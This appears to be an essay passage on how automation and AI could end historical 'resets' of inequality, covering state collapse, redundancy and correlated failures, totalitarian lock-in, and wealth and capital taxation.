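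Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why elites have sometimes given up power as well as money. A government can promise higher spending while crowds fill the streets, then cut it when they go home. Extending the vote made the promise more believable because it gave the poor lasting influence over taxes. Workers facing automation have a worse version of this problem, because once they go home they might never be able to threaten the government again. A promise of future benefits would therefore be worth little to them. Shares in the companies that own the machines, or a real say in who commands the security robots, would be worth more. But workers would have to win these while soldiers could still refuse orders, since a government with a completely obedient army could take either back.

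### The power to destroy

If workers could no longer strike, they might still have the power to destroy, which Trammell and Patel hope could preserve democracy in a mild form. They compare this to fitness, which people used to get from physical work and many now get from the gym. Similarly, a society could deliberately share out power that work no longer provides.

It would be hard to find a weapon strong enough to win people a say in the laws but too weak to cause a catastrophe. A strike needs thousands of people to agree, so a cause with little support can't use it, whereas a weapon that one person can use requires no one else's agreement. In a country of 100 million, if one person in a million were willing to use it in any given year, there would be about 100 attacks a year. The government would also struggle to bargain with the attackers, because satisfying one would not stop the others.

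A better design would require many people to act together and would disable something without killing anyone. For example, security robots might shut down if a million citizens withdrew their consent at the same time. This would restore a check much like human soldiers' ability to refuse orders, but the public would hold it directly. Trammell and Patel do not propose a particular mechanism. This one would work only if the government could not secretly remove it, fake the count or arrest the first people to use it.

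Without such a design, the power to destroy might strengthen rulers, because police could use surveillance meant for would-be attackers to find the first few people willing to join a protest.

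## Collapse and automated economies

A state can collapse without an invasion or a successful uprising when it can no longer collect taxes, pay its officials or enforce its laws. Scheidel argues that the rich then lose most, because they depend on the state for their offices and protection. A landlord's title to distant fields was worth little once no court would evict a tenant who stopped paying rent. The earliest known cases are Old Kingdom Egypt and the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia, about 4,000 years ago. The collapse researcher Luke Kemp reports in *The rewards of ruin* that the graves of Egyptian commoners became richer after the pharaoh's government broke down.

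AI could prevent such a collapse. It could also keep the economy running through one, in which case somebody would still control the machines.

### Why complex societies fall apart

In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of social, political or economic complexity. Societies solve problems by adding specialists, institutions and rules, which take labour, money and energy. People try the solutions that need the fewest resources first, so each later one tends to bring less benefit for the resources it uses. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers got 50 per cent more milk from each cow through better feeding, cleaner barns and winter milking, but their output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent. After a long period of diminishing returns, a society has few spare resources to meet a new crisis. It may then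 collapse, although Tainter thinks it can also survive by simplifying itself or by finding more energy to support further complexity.

Automation would be a way of paying with energy, since electricity would do work that clerks and engineers do now. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that $C$ units of complexity bring a society benefits worth $20\sqrt{C}$ and cost $c$ each. Its surplus is

$$S = 20\sqrt{C} - cC.$$

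If each unit of complexity costs 1, the surplus peaks at 100 when a society has 100 units. If AI halves the cost, the best level rises to 400 units and the surplus doubles to 200. But if the AI then fails and the cost returns to 1, a society with 400 units has no surplus. To regain its original surplus of 100, it would have to shed three-quarters of its complexity, which would be a collapse by Tainter's definition if it happened quickly. Automation could therefore make collapse less likely while the AI works, but much worse if it fails.

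Tainter sees diminishing returns in research too. Teams have grown while patents per inventor have dropped, and "barring unforeseen developments" he expects innovation to become unproductive or unaffordable, according to Utah State University. Automated research might be such a development, but it would not necessarily solve the problem for good. If each round of discoveries takes ten times as much work as the last, a thousandfold fall in the cost of research would allow only three more rounds on the same budget.

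Kemp puts more of the blame on inequality. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) is about "Goliaths", his term for societies built on hierarchies enforced with violence. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that their elites take more and more from everyone else, partly because wealth can buy lobbyists, loyal clients and even private armies, which bring in more wealth. In his account, this eventually weakens the society until it collapses.

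Automation might end this kind of decline, because an elite with machines would depend much less on the people it impoverished. Kemp does not expect that. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026) describes a talk in which he argued that AI is more likely to accelerate problems than to solve them unless ordinary people get more control over it, and that more equal societies are better at surviving crises. His evidence comes from societies that needed their people's labour, so it is a poor guide to one that does not. It is more relevant to the years before that, when a state that still needed taxpayers, soldiers and engineers could lose their support while AI made its richest citizens much richer.

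### Forecasts, natural disasters and spare copies

MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that AI would help leaders avoid mistakes that lose them power, and that people could predict and manage almost any environmental risk. A drought seems to have struck around the time Old Kingdom Egypt fell, and a government with a few years' warning could have stored more grain. But a forecast helps only if somebody acts on it, and MacAskill doesn't estimate how many past rulers fell because they failed to foresee a danger rather than because they saw it and failed to agree on what to do.

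*AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. That is roughly 1 in a million a year. Even at that rate, an order meant to be permanent would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, assuming nothing else could overturn it.

AI could lower that risk further. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust, which can block sunlight for years and kill plants and the animals that eat them. An automated economy could run without sunlight, using nuclear power or several years' worth of stored energy. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, did its worldwide damage mainly through the atmosphere, though a big enough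 asteroid would melt the Earth's surface and destroy everything on it.

Machines would get through a decade of darkened skies more easily than people would. Rulers who still needed workers and soldiers would have to feed them, but rulers who didn't could store enough food for themselves and their families and stay in power while most of the population starved. Some other natural events would do more harm to an automated economy than to a farming one. A solar storm does little harm to a village without electricity, but one in March 1989 cut off power to most of Quebec for about nine hours.

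*AGI and Lock-in* describes a general defence in which an institution spreads everything it needs for recovery across many places and replaces whatever a local disaster destroys. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a government could keep copies of its laws, records and AI officials in hundreds of places. If an earthquake destroyed the capital, the knowledge of how to run the country would survive elsewhere. AI systems could also produce the energy and materials the government needed and do its administrative work, so it wouldn't collapse if unpaid human officials stopped working.

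### Failures that reach every copy

Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of something essential, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost over a century. The chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. Now add a 1 per cent chance of a single event that destroys them all. If $q$ is the chance of that common cause, $p$ is each copy's own chance of loss and $n$ is the number of copies, the total risk is

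$$P = q + (1-q)p^n,$$

which is about 1 per cent, or 100 million times as high as before. Most of the copies now add almost nothing. Three would bring the risk down to 1.1 per cent, and the other seven remove only the last tenth of a point. At 1 per cent a century, the institution would last about 10,000 years on average.

Keeping copies far apart does not protect against a flaw in software that every site runs. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that close supervision would catch bugs that copy themselves, and notes that biological viruses evolve through copying errors, which digital systems can almost eliminate. But perfect copying would also preserve any flaw in the original design.

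An institution might even have reasons to create a common weakness. If AI systems in different places each interpreted the institution's goals, they could reach different conclusions and come into conflict. The paper therefore suggests a central interpreter, but notes that this would create a single point of failure. To address this, it proposes that several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts on their answer. They would have to differ enough to avoid making the same mistakes, but still be similar enough to agree.

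In several recent outages, a single fault disabled many systems at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines around the world cancelled flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, shops and games for much of a day. Amazon used three redundant programs to keep a database's internet address up to date, but two of them fell out of sync and left the address blank, so the redundancy contributed to the failure. A month later, the internet company Cloudflare sent an oversized file to machines across its network, crashing the software that read it.

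None of these failures lasted more than a few days for most users, and none brought down a government. They show that redundant systems can fail together, but not how often a failure would be bad enough to destroy a state. Recovery was possible because so much else still worked. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, Spain's grid operator restarted its network partly with electricity from France and Morocco. If a world government's whole network failed, it would have no neighbours to help it recover.

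Hardware is much harder to duplicate than software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell roughly 60 per cent of the world's cloud computing. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, by common estimates, and it needs machines that only ASML produces. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said that more than 70 per cent of its chip-making tools were running again within ten hours, but a war over Taiwan could close its factories for far longer. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and robots might eventually make new factories cheap to build, so this dependence could ease before any government relied on AI for its survival.

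AI systems from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

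This matters for any plan to protect a state by having several AI systems vote. If three systems each make a disastrous choice 10 per cent of the time, and always make the same errors, the majority will still choose disastrously 10 per cent of the time. Test questions are very different from a national emergency, but a government would be unwise to assume that three suppliers would give it three independent judgments.

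### Who would control the machines

Past collapses reduced inequality partly because much of the wealth disappeared, so there was less for anyone to take. In an automated economy, the power stations, factories and robots could keep working after the state collapsed, and all that wealth would still be there to take.

Kemp cites a review of 28 premodern states that compared their inequality with the highest level possible, at which one person takes everything that others don't need to survive. On average, they were more than three-quarters of the way to that limit. The limit itself depends on how rich a society is. If average income is $m$ times what people need to survive, the highest possible Gini coefficient is

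$$G_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

When average income is twice subsistence, the limit on inequality is 0.5. If a collapse cuts average income to 1.2 times subsistence, the limit drops to 0.17, and inequality must be low whoever is in charge. In an automated economy with an average income of 20 times subsistence, the limit is 0.95, and it stays there as long as the machines keep working. A collapse that left the machines running could remove their owners without making incomes more equal.

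The owners might keep their position if the machines went on enforcing their rights. If police robots and MacAskill's constitutional AI outlasted the politicians, property law would still work, and it would be debatable whether the state had collapsed. But the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* that a ruling institution could do without people assumes that nobody can challenge that institution. A private owner with robot workers and guards could perhaps manage without a state, but this is only an inference. Such an owner would not need tenants to pay rent or police to collect it, but might have to fight off other owners who also had robots.

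Some owners can already protect property in places where the police won't help them. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost \$5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. The dealer locked the machines remotely, and CNN reported that the people who shipped some to Chechnya could not start them. But the lock depended on companies and networks in countries with functioning governments, and the thieves could sell the machines for parts.

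Control might instead pass to whoever could give the machines orders. Most large fortunes consist of shares and other legal claims. Without courts, the engineers or security chiefs who ran an automated factory would have little reason to keep paying dividends to shareholders. This too is an inference, though Kemp's account of past collapses supports it. After Somalia's government fell in 1991, warlords and traditional groups took over. Kemp argues that the violence in a collapse comes mostly from small groups of armed men, often former soldiers, who are trying to build a new state. He cites a study of 3,539 skeletons from the ancient Near East, which found that violence rose when the first states formed and again when new empires replaced those of the late Bronze Age.

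An automated economy might be especially easy for a new ruler to take over. Kemp told The Great Simplification that the first states arose where a small group could monopolise the best weapons, where people could not easily leave, and where food was easy to see, steal and store. Grain was such a food, but the bananas, yams and taro of Papua New Guinea were not, and farmers there never formed a state. Kemp does not extend the argument to AI, but parts of it seem to apply. One person might be able to command a whole robot army, and a power station cannot be hidden. Chips are less like grain because they wear out, so a warlord who seized a data centre but not the factories that supplied it could use it only until its chips failed.

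How much owners lost could therefore depend on how they held their wealth. If the state collapsed, a founder who personally commanded a company's robots might lose very little, while a pension fund with shares in the same company could lose everything. Wealth would then be more concentrated than before.

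## Whether losing the resets would be good or bad

It would be good to prevent collapses that ruin a country and leave its wealth more concentrated than before. But some past resets helped the people who survived them, and a few removed governments that nothing else seemed able to remove. Whether we should welcome the end of resets depends largely on how far peaceful politics could achieve the same benefits.

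### What resets cost

According to *The only conquerors of inequality are the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse* (Scheidel, 2017), the Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans and about half the people of England. Real wages in England eventually rose by about 150 per cent, but they peaked roughly a century after the first outbreak, so most of the people who benefited were born after it. By about 1600, inequality had returned to its old level.

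Wage figures can make such a disaster look like progress. If half of all workers die and the rest earn 2.5 times as much as before, total wages rise by a quarter, but the only loss from each death included in that total is the worker's wage.

The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, by common estimates, and the famine that followed Mao's collectivisation of farming killed perhaps 30 million more. Much of the levelling came from the destruction of wealth. When a bomb flattens a factory, the gap between its owner and a labourer narrows, but the labourer gains nothing. Scheidel calls it "good news" that none of his four levellers is likely to return soon.

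Future shocks could be worse than any of these. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been harmless or had mixed effects, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one in a kitchen, cities might not have survived the discovery, and nobody knew beforehand that this would be impossible. A shock of that kind might leave no survivors to benefit from the reset.

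Bostrom argues that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such technologies. He thinks the strength of this reason for wanting them is roughly proportional to the chance that his hypothesis is true. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the proposal, but a commenter on the essay points out that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of giving anyone so much control.

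### Orders that could not correct themselves

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. He thinks most of it was an attempt to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, a regime that machines had made completely secure would not necessarily become gentler.

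Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand (passage reproduced in Econlib 2008). He admits that this involves guesswork. In his essay, he also puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one.

He explains on Econlib (2005) that while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either let its future leaders learn from them, and risk those leaders losing faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face that choice.

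Taken at face value, Caplan's figures imply that if permanent tyranny were as bad as the destruction of civilisation, Bostrom's remedy, a world government, would have to cut the chance of destruction by about 25 percentage points over the same period to be worth the risk. That probably overstates the danger, because Caplan's 25 per cent covers every way a world government might form. One that began with a conquest seems much more likely to turn totalitarian than one that democracies set up by treaty.

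The Third Reich is the clearest case of an order that needed a violent end. German officers failed to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, so foreign armies had to remove his government.

Less monstrous orders can also become hard to change. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies slowly accumulate groups, such as cartels, professional bodies and trade unions, that lobby for a larger share of the national income. Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than consumers or taxpayers, but even they need time to do it.

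Suppose that such a group earns a share $s$ of national income, and that a new regulation would bring it a gain of $G$ while costing society as a whole $L$. The group bears only its own share of the loss, so it will want the regulation whenever

$$G > sL.$$

A group with 1 per cent of national income will support a regulation that costs society up to 100 times what the group gains. Olson thought such groups had slowed Britain's growth after 1945. In Germany and Japan, he thought, dictatorship and defeat had broken them up and cleared the way for the countries' economic miracles.

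The main objection is that Germany and Japan were catching up, by rebuilding ruined factories and copying American technology. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person between 1950 and 1973 grew by about 8 per cent a year in Japan, 5 per cent in West Germany and 2.4 per cent in Britain. But it also grew by more than 5 per cent in Portugal, which was poor and had kept the same dictatorship since before the war. Defeat also cleared away less than Olson's theory requires. Japan's economic ministries survived the occupation, and many of the companies that the Americans had separated soon regrouped.

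Sweden became one of the richest countries in the world despite its powerful unions and long peace. Olson replied that its unions and employers' federations were so large that they bore much of the damage they caused, which is consistent with his formula. Statistical tests of Olson's theory have given mixed results. Researchers often estimate the strength of a country's interest groups by the years since its last upheaval, which makes it hard to tell Olson's effect from ordinary recovery from the upheaval.

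Even if Olson was right about the problem, war is not the only remedy. British governments passed laws in the 1980s that greatly weakened the unions, and Olson thought that free trade and larger common markets could undermine cartels. But a government still has to be willing to use these remedies.

### What replaces the old order

A reset improves matters only if what follows is better by more than the upheaval costs. If the present order is worth $V$, the average replacement $R$ and the upheaval costs $c$, the change is

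$$R - c - V.$$

Suppose an upheaval does 1 unit of harm and replaces the old order with one worth 5 units. The result is a net loss of 3 if the old order was worth 7, and a net gain of 2 if it was worth 2.

Suppose half of all orders are worth 8 and half are worth 2, replacements are worth 5 on average, and the upheaval itself does 1 unit of damage. Overturning a good order then loses 4 on average, and overturning a bad one gains 2. If resets hit both kinds equally often, each reset loses 1 on average, which is the damage from the upheaval. Resets do good overall only if bad orders fall more than twice as often as good ones.

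History gives only weak grounds for thinking that resets improve government. Plague strikes good and bad governments alike, and war removes weak ones. Revolutions should do better, since people rarely rise against a government they like, but the replacement may be terrible. In a comment on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers who enjoy risk, and that prospects stay bleak until the founding generation has died.

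Replacements also vary enormously. The defeat of 1945 gave western Germany a democracy and eastern Germany a Communist dictatorship, because different armies had arrived.

A reset does more good under bad rulers, and more harm under good ones, if the order it overturns could otherwise have lasted for ages. Suppose the values above are yearly and the upheaval does a one-time harm of 20. Replacing an order worth 2 with one worth 5 would then make up for that harm in about seven years. The upheaval would do more harm than good if the old order would have fallen in five years anyway, but far more good than harm if AI would have preserved it for a million. By the same reasoning, losing a good order that could have lasted a million years would be a disaster.

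MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that a collapse of civilisation would improve people's values. He thinks the survivors would probably rebuild, but he argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and owed a great deal to particular campaigners. If so, a rebuilt civilisation might have railways and computers and still keep slaves. It could also avoid some of our mistakes, such as the way we treat farm animals. If present values are better than those most industrial societies would have reached, we should expect a collapse to make them worse.

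### Change that people endorse

An order could be safe from catastrophe and still be able to change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Nobody could overturn it by force, but its citizens could still vote to change its laws or leaders.

A vote does far less harm than a war and is more likely to remove a government that people dislike. The paper adds that some stability may be necessary to keep options open, since a society that could change in any way might lock in something terrible.

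Germany's constitution of 1949 already works a little like this. Two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament can amend most of it, but no majority may abolish its protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. The constitution relies on judges, officials and soldiers to obey it. AI systems could enforce a similar rule far more reliably, including any mistakes in it. The paper therefore warns that such an institution might need to use many of the same methods as one that locked in specific values, while leaving out anything that blocked moral progress.

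The founders would also have to decide whose votes count. If a British government in 1800 had made its constitution stable against everything except votes in Parliament, a small minority of men would have held the only legal means of change. They did later extend the vote, but partly because they feared revolution, and perfect security would have removed that fear. Ending the resets could therefore weaken even the peaceful methods of reform meant to replace them.

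### Whether wealth can become more equal in peace

The economist Daniel Waldenström believes that most of the twentieth century's levelling did not depend on violence. His *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation* (2025) summarises the case he made in his book *Richer and More Equal*. In the early 1900s, the richest 1 per cent held well over half of all private wealth in Western countries. By the 1970s their share had fallen to about a fifth in much of western Europe, where it is now roughly a quarter or less. In the United States it has climbed back to between 35 and 40 per cent.

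Waldenström finds that other people got richer faster than the rich did, and that the rich mostly did not get poorer. Suppose, for example, that the richest 1 per cent start with 60 units of wealth and everybody else has 40. If the wealth of the richest doubles and everybody else's grows twelvefold, the top share falls from 60 to 20 per cent, although neither group has lost wealth.

He credits democracy, education and rising wages, which let ordinary people save. In 1900, between 20 and 30 per cent of households owned their homes. By the late twentieth century, often 50 to 70 per cent did. Homes and pension savings now make up about three-quarters of private wealth.

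His best evidence against Scheidel is that wealth became more equal in Sweden and Spain, where the world wars destroyed nothing, much as it did in France, Germany and Britain. But neither is a clear example of peaceful levelling, because Spain had a devastating civil war in the 1930s and Sweden, though neutral, mobilised in wartime.

The wars may also have destroyed less wealth than historians once thought. *Wealth and History* (Waldenström 2021) reports that Britain's private wealth before 1914 was probably about 4.5 times its national income. Piketty and Gabriel Zucman had put it at 7, partly because for much of the nineteenth century their figures included southern Ireland's wealth but left out its income. Waldenström accepts that the data remain very uncertain, and that the wars may have had lasting effects in France and Germany.

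Part of the disagreement is about what led governments to adopt high taxes and public spending. Scheidel doubts that they would have done so without the Depression and the wars, or that they could do so now that capital moves so easily between countries, though he doesn't deny that these policies reduce inequality. It is hard to test what Sweden would have done in a century without world wars, but Latin America offers a more recent case. Green objects that inequality fell in many countries there in recent decades without any such catastrophe.

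Piketty (2025) is more optimistic than he was in 2013. In *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, he sees a long movement towards equality since the late eighteenth century, in legal status and political power as well as property. He does not think it was peaceful. The French Revolution ended the nobility's privileges, a slave revolt in what is now Haiti began the end of Atlantic slavery, and strikes and unions won better terms for workers. He doubts that Western owners would have accepted social security and progressive income taxes without pressure from the Soviet Union.

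But he thinks such struggles are necessary but not enough, because people find it easier to condemn an unjust institution than to agree on a better one. Russia abolished private property and then became what he calls the world capital of oligarchs.

Piketty's account lies between the other two. Most of the struggles he describes were far smaller than a world war, so levelling doesn't have to kill millions. But the struggles worked because ordinary people could disrupt the economy or threaten the government. If AI takes that power away, both his reasons for optimism and Scheidel's levellers weaken.

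### What automation would do to wages, homes and pensions

The peaceful levelling Waldenström describes began with wages, which let people buy homes and build up pensions. If machines replaced human labour, people without capital would have little income to save. People who already owned assets would keep them, but those assets might not be the kind that gained value.

Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house is among the assets least suited to gain value from automation, because it isn't used to make robots or chips and much of its value comes from being near other people and their jobs. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. They own only 1 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent.

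A household might own a home worth \$200,000 and have a pension fund that holds \$100,000 in shares. If shares rose tenfold in value and the home's value stayed the same, the household's wealth would grow fourfold, from \$300,000 to \$1.2 million. The wealth of an investor who held only shares would grow tenfold. The household would be much better off in absolute terms but would have lost ground relative to the investor.

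Pensions would protect existing savers better than homes would, but young people start a pension by saving from their wages. Without wages, they would depend on gifts and inheritances, and someone whose parents spent everything might never catch up. Poor countries would have the same difficulty. They have been catching up by combining imported machines with cheap labour, and cheap labour would no longer be an advantage.

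That leaves taxation, which governments would need to change even if they did not care about equality. In the Netherlands in 2022, taxes on labour raised revenue equal to 25.6 per cent of national output, according to Waldenström's position paper. Taxes on consumption raised 11.6 per cent, taxes on capital income and property 4.3 per cent and inheritance tax 0.2 per cent. If wages disappeared, the Dutch government would lose about three-fifths of this revenue. To make up the loss from capital, it would have to collect about seven times as much in capital taxes.

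### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital, or at least on capital income, would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality after full automation. They prefer to tax the capital itself, because that would spread ownership as well as income, and so some of the power that ownership brings. If governments taxed spending instead, the rich could avoid some of the tax by waiting to spend until a friendlier government lowered it.

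The tax would not have to be enormous to stop the largest fortunes from growing faster than the rest. If the largest grew by 18 per cent a year and the rest by 16 per cent, an annual tax of about 1.7 per cent on the largest would keep the ratio between them constant. Reducing that ratio would take a higher tax.

But the tax could also slow growth. Today, growth in rich countries depends mainly on new technology, whereas in a fully automated economy it would depend on how much people reinvested. If the tax discouraged saving and lowered growth from 18 to 16 per cent a year, after a century the economy would be less than a fifth of the size it would otherwise have been. Trammell and Patel accept that growth would suffer but still recommend the tax to anyone who wants to limit inequality. They suggest relying especially on inheritance taxes, since people tend to care less about what they leave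 than about what they can spend. Waldenström objects that existing inheritance taxes raise little and that rich families often avoid them. He would rather tax dividends and profits than wealth.

The harder problem is that capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. She can leave her existing machines where they are and put all her profits into the other country. If nothing wears out and she reinvests everything, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the other after

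$$t = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln(1+r)}$$

years, where $r$ is her rate of return. At 5 per cent this takes more than eight years, at 20 per cent a little over two, and at 100 per cent about seven months. If the machines wear out quickly, she can move faster still by replacing them abroad. Robot factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers either, and some might operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax system.

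Land and minerals can't be moved abroad, but they earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, so a tax on them could not raise enough. Trammell and Patel also consider making it easier for small savers to pool their money and earn the returns that large investors get. Another option is to require the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year.

An effective tax would therefore need many countries to take part. In 2024, Brazil proposed a minimum tax on billionaires to the G20, a group of large economies. Piketty reports that the US government was very hostile to the plan, India gave it little support, and European governments neither fully backed nor completely opposed it. The G20 did not adopt it, but he thinks a coalition of countries may well adopt it later. He notes that most economists were also sceptical of progressive income tax in the early 1900s, before top rates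 reached 80 or 90 per cent. But those rates followed the First World War, so the precedent also supports Scheidel's argument.

Piketty expects poorer countries to gain influence as America's share of world output falls towards 10 or 15 per cent. Automation could reverse that trend. If the United States came to produce most of the world's output, as Davidson thinks it might, a coalition of other countries would have little power to make it join.

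Countries that cooperate can put pressure on tax havens. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland then gave up its banking secrecy. That worked because Switzerland needed American business more than the United States needed Swiss banks. Today's havens have small economies because they have few workers. In an automated world, the haven that attracted the most capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. AI might help governments detect cheating and make credible promises to one another, but a coalition could make havens comply much more easily before full automation than after.
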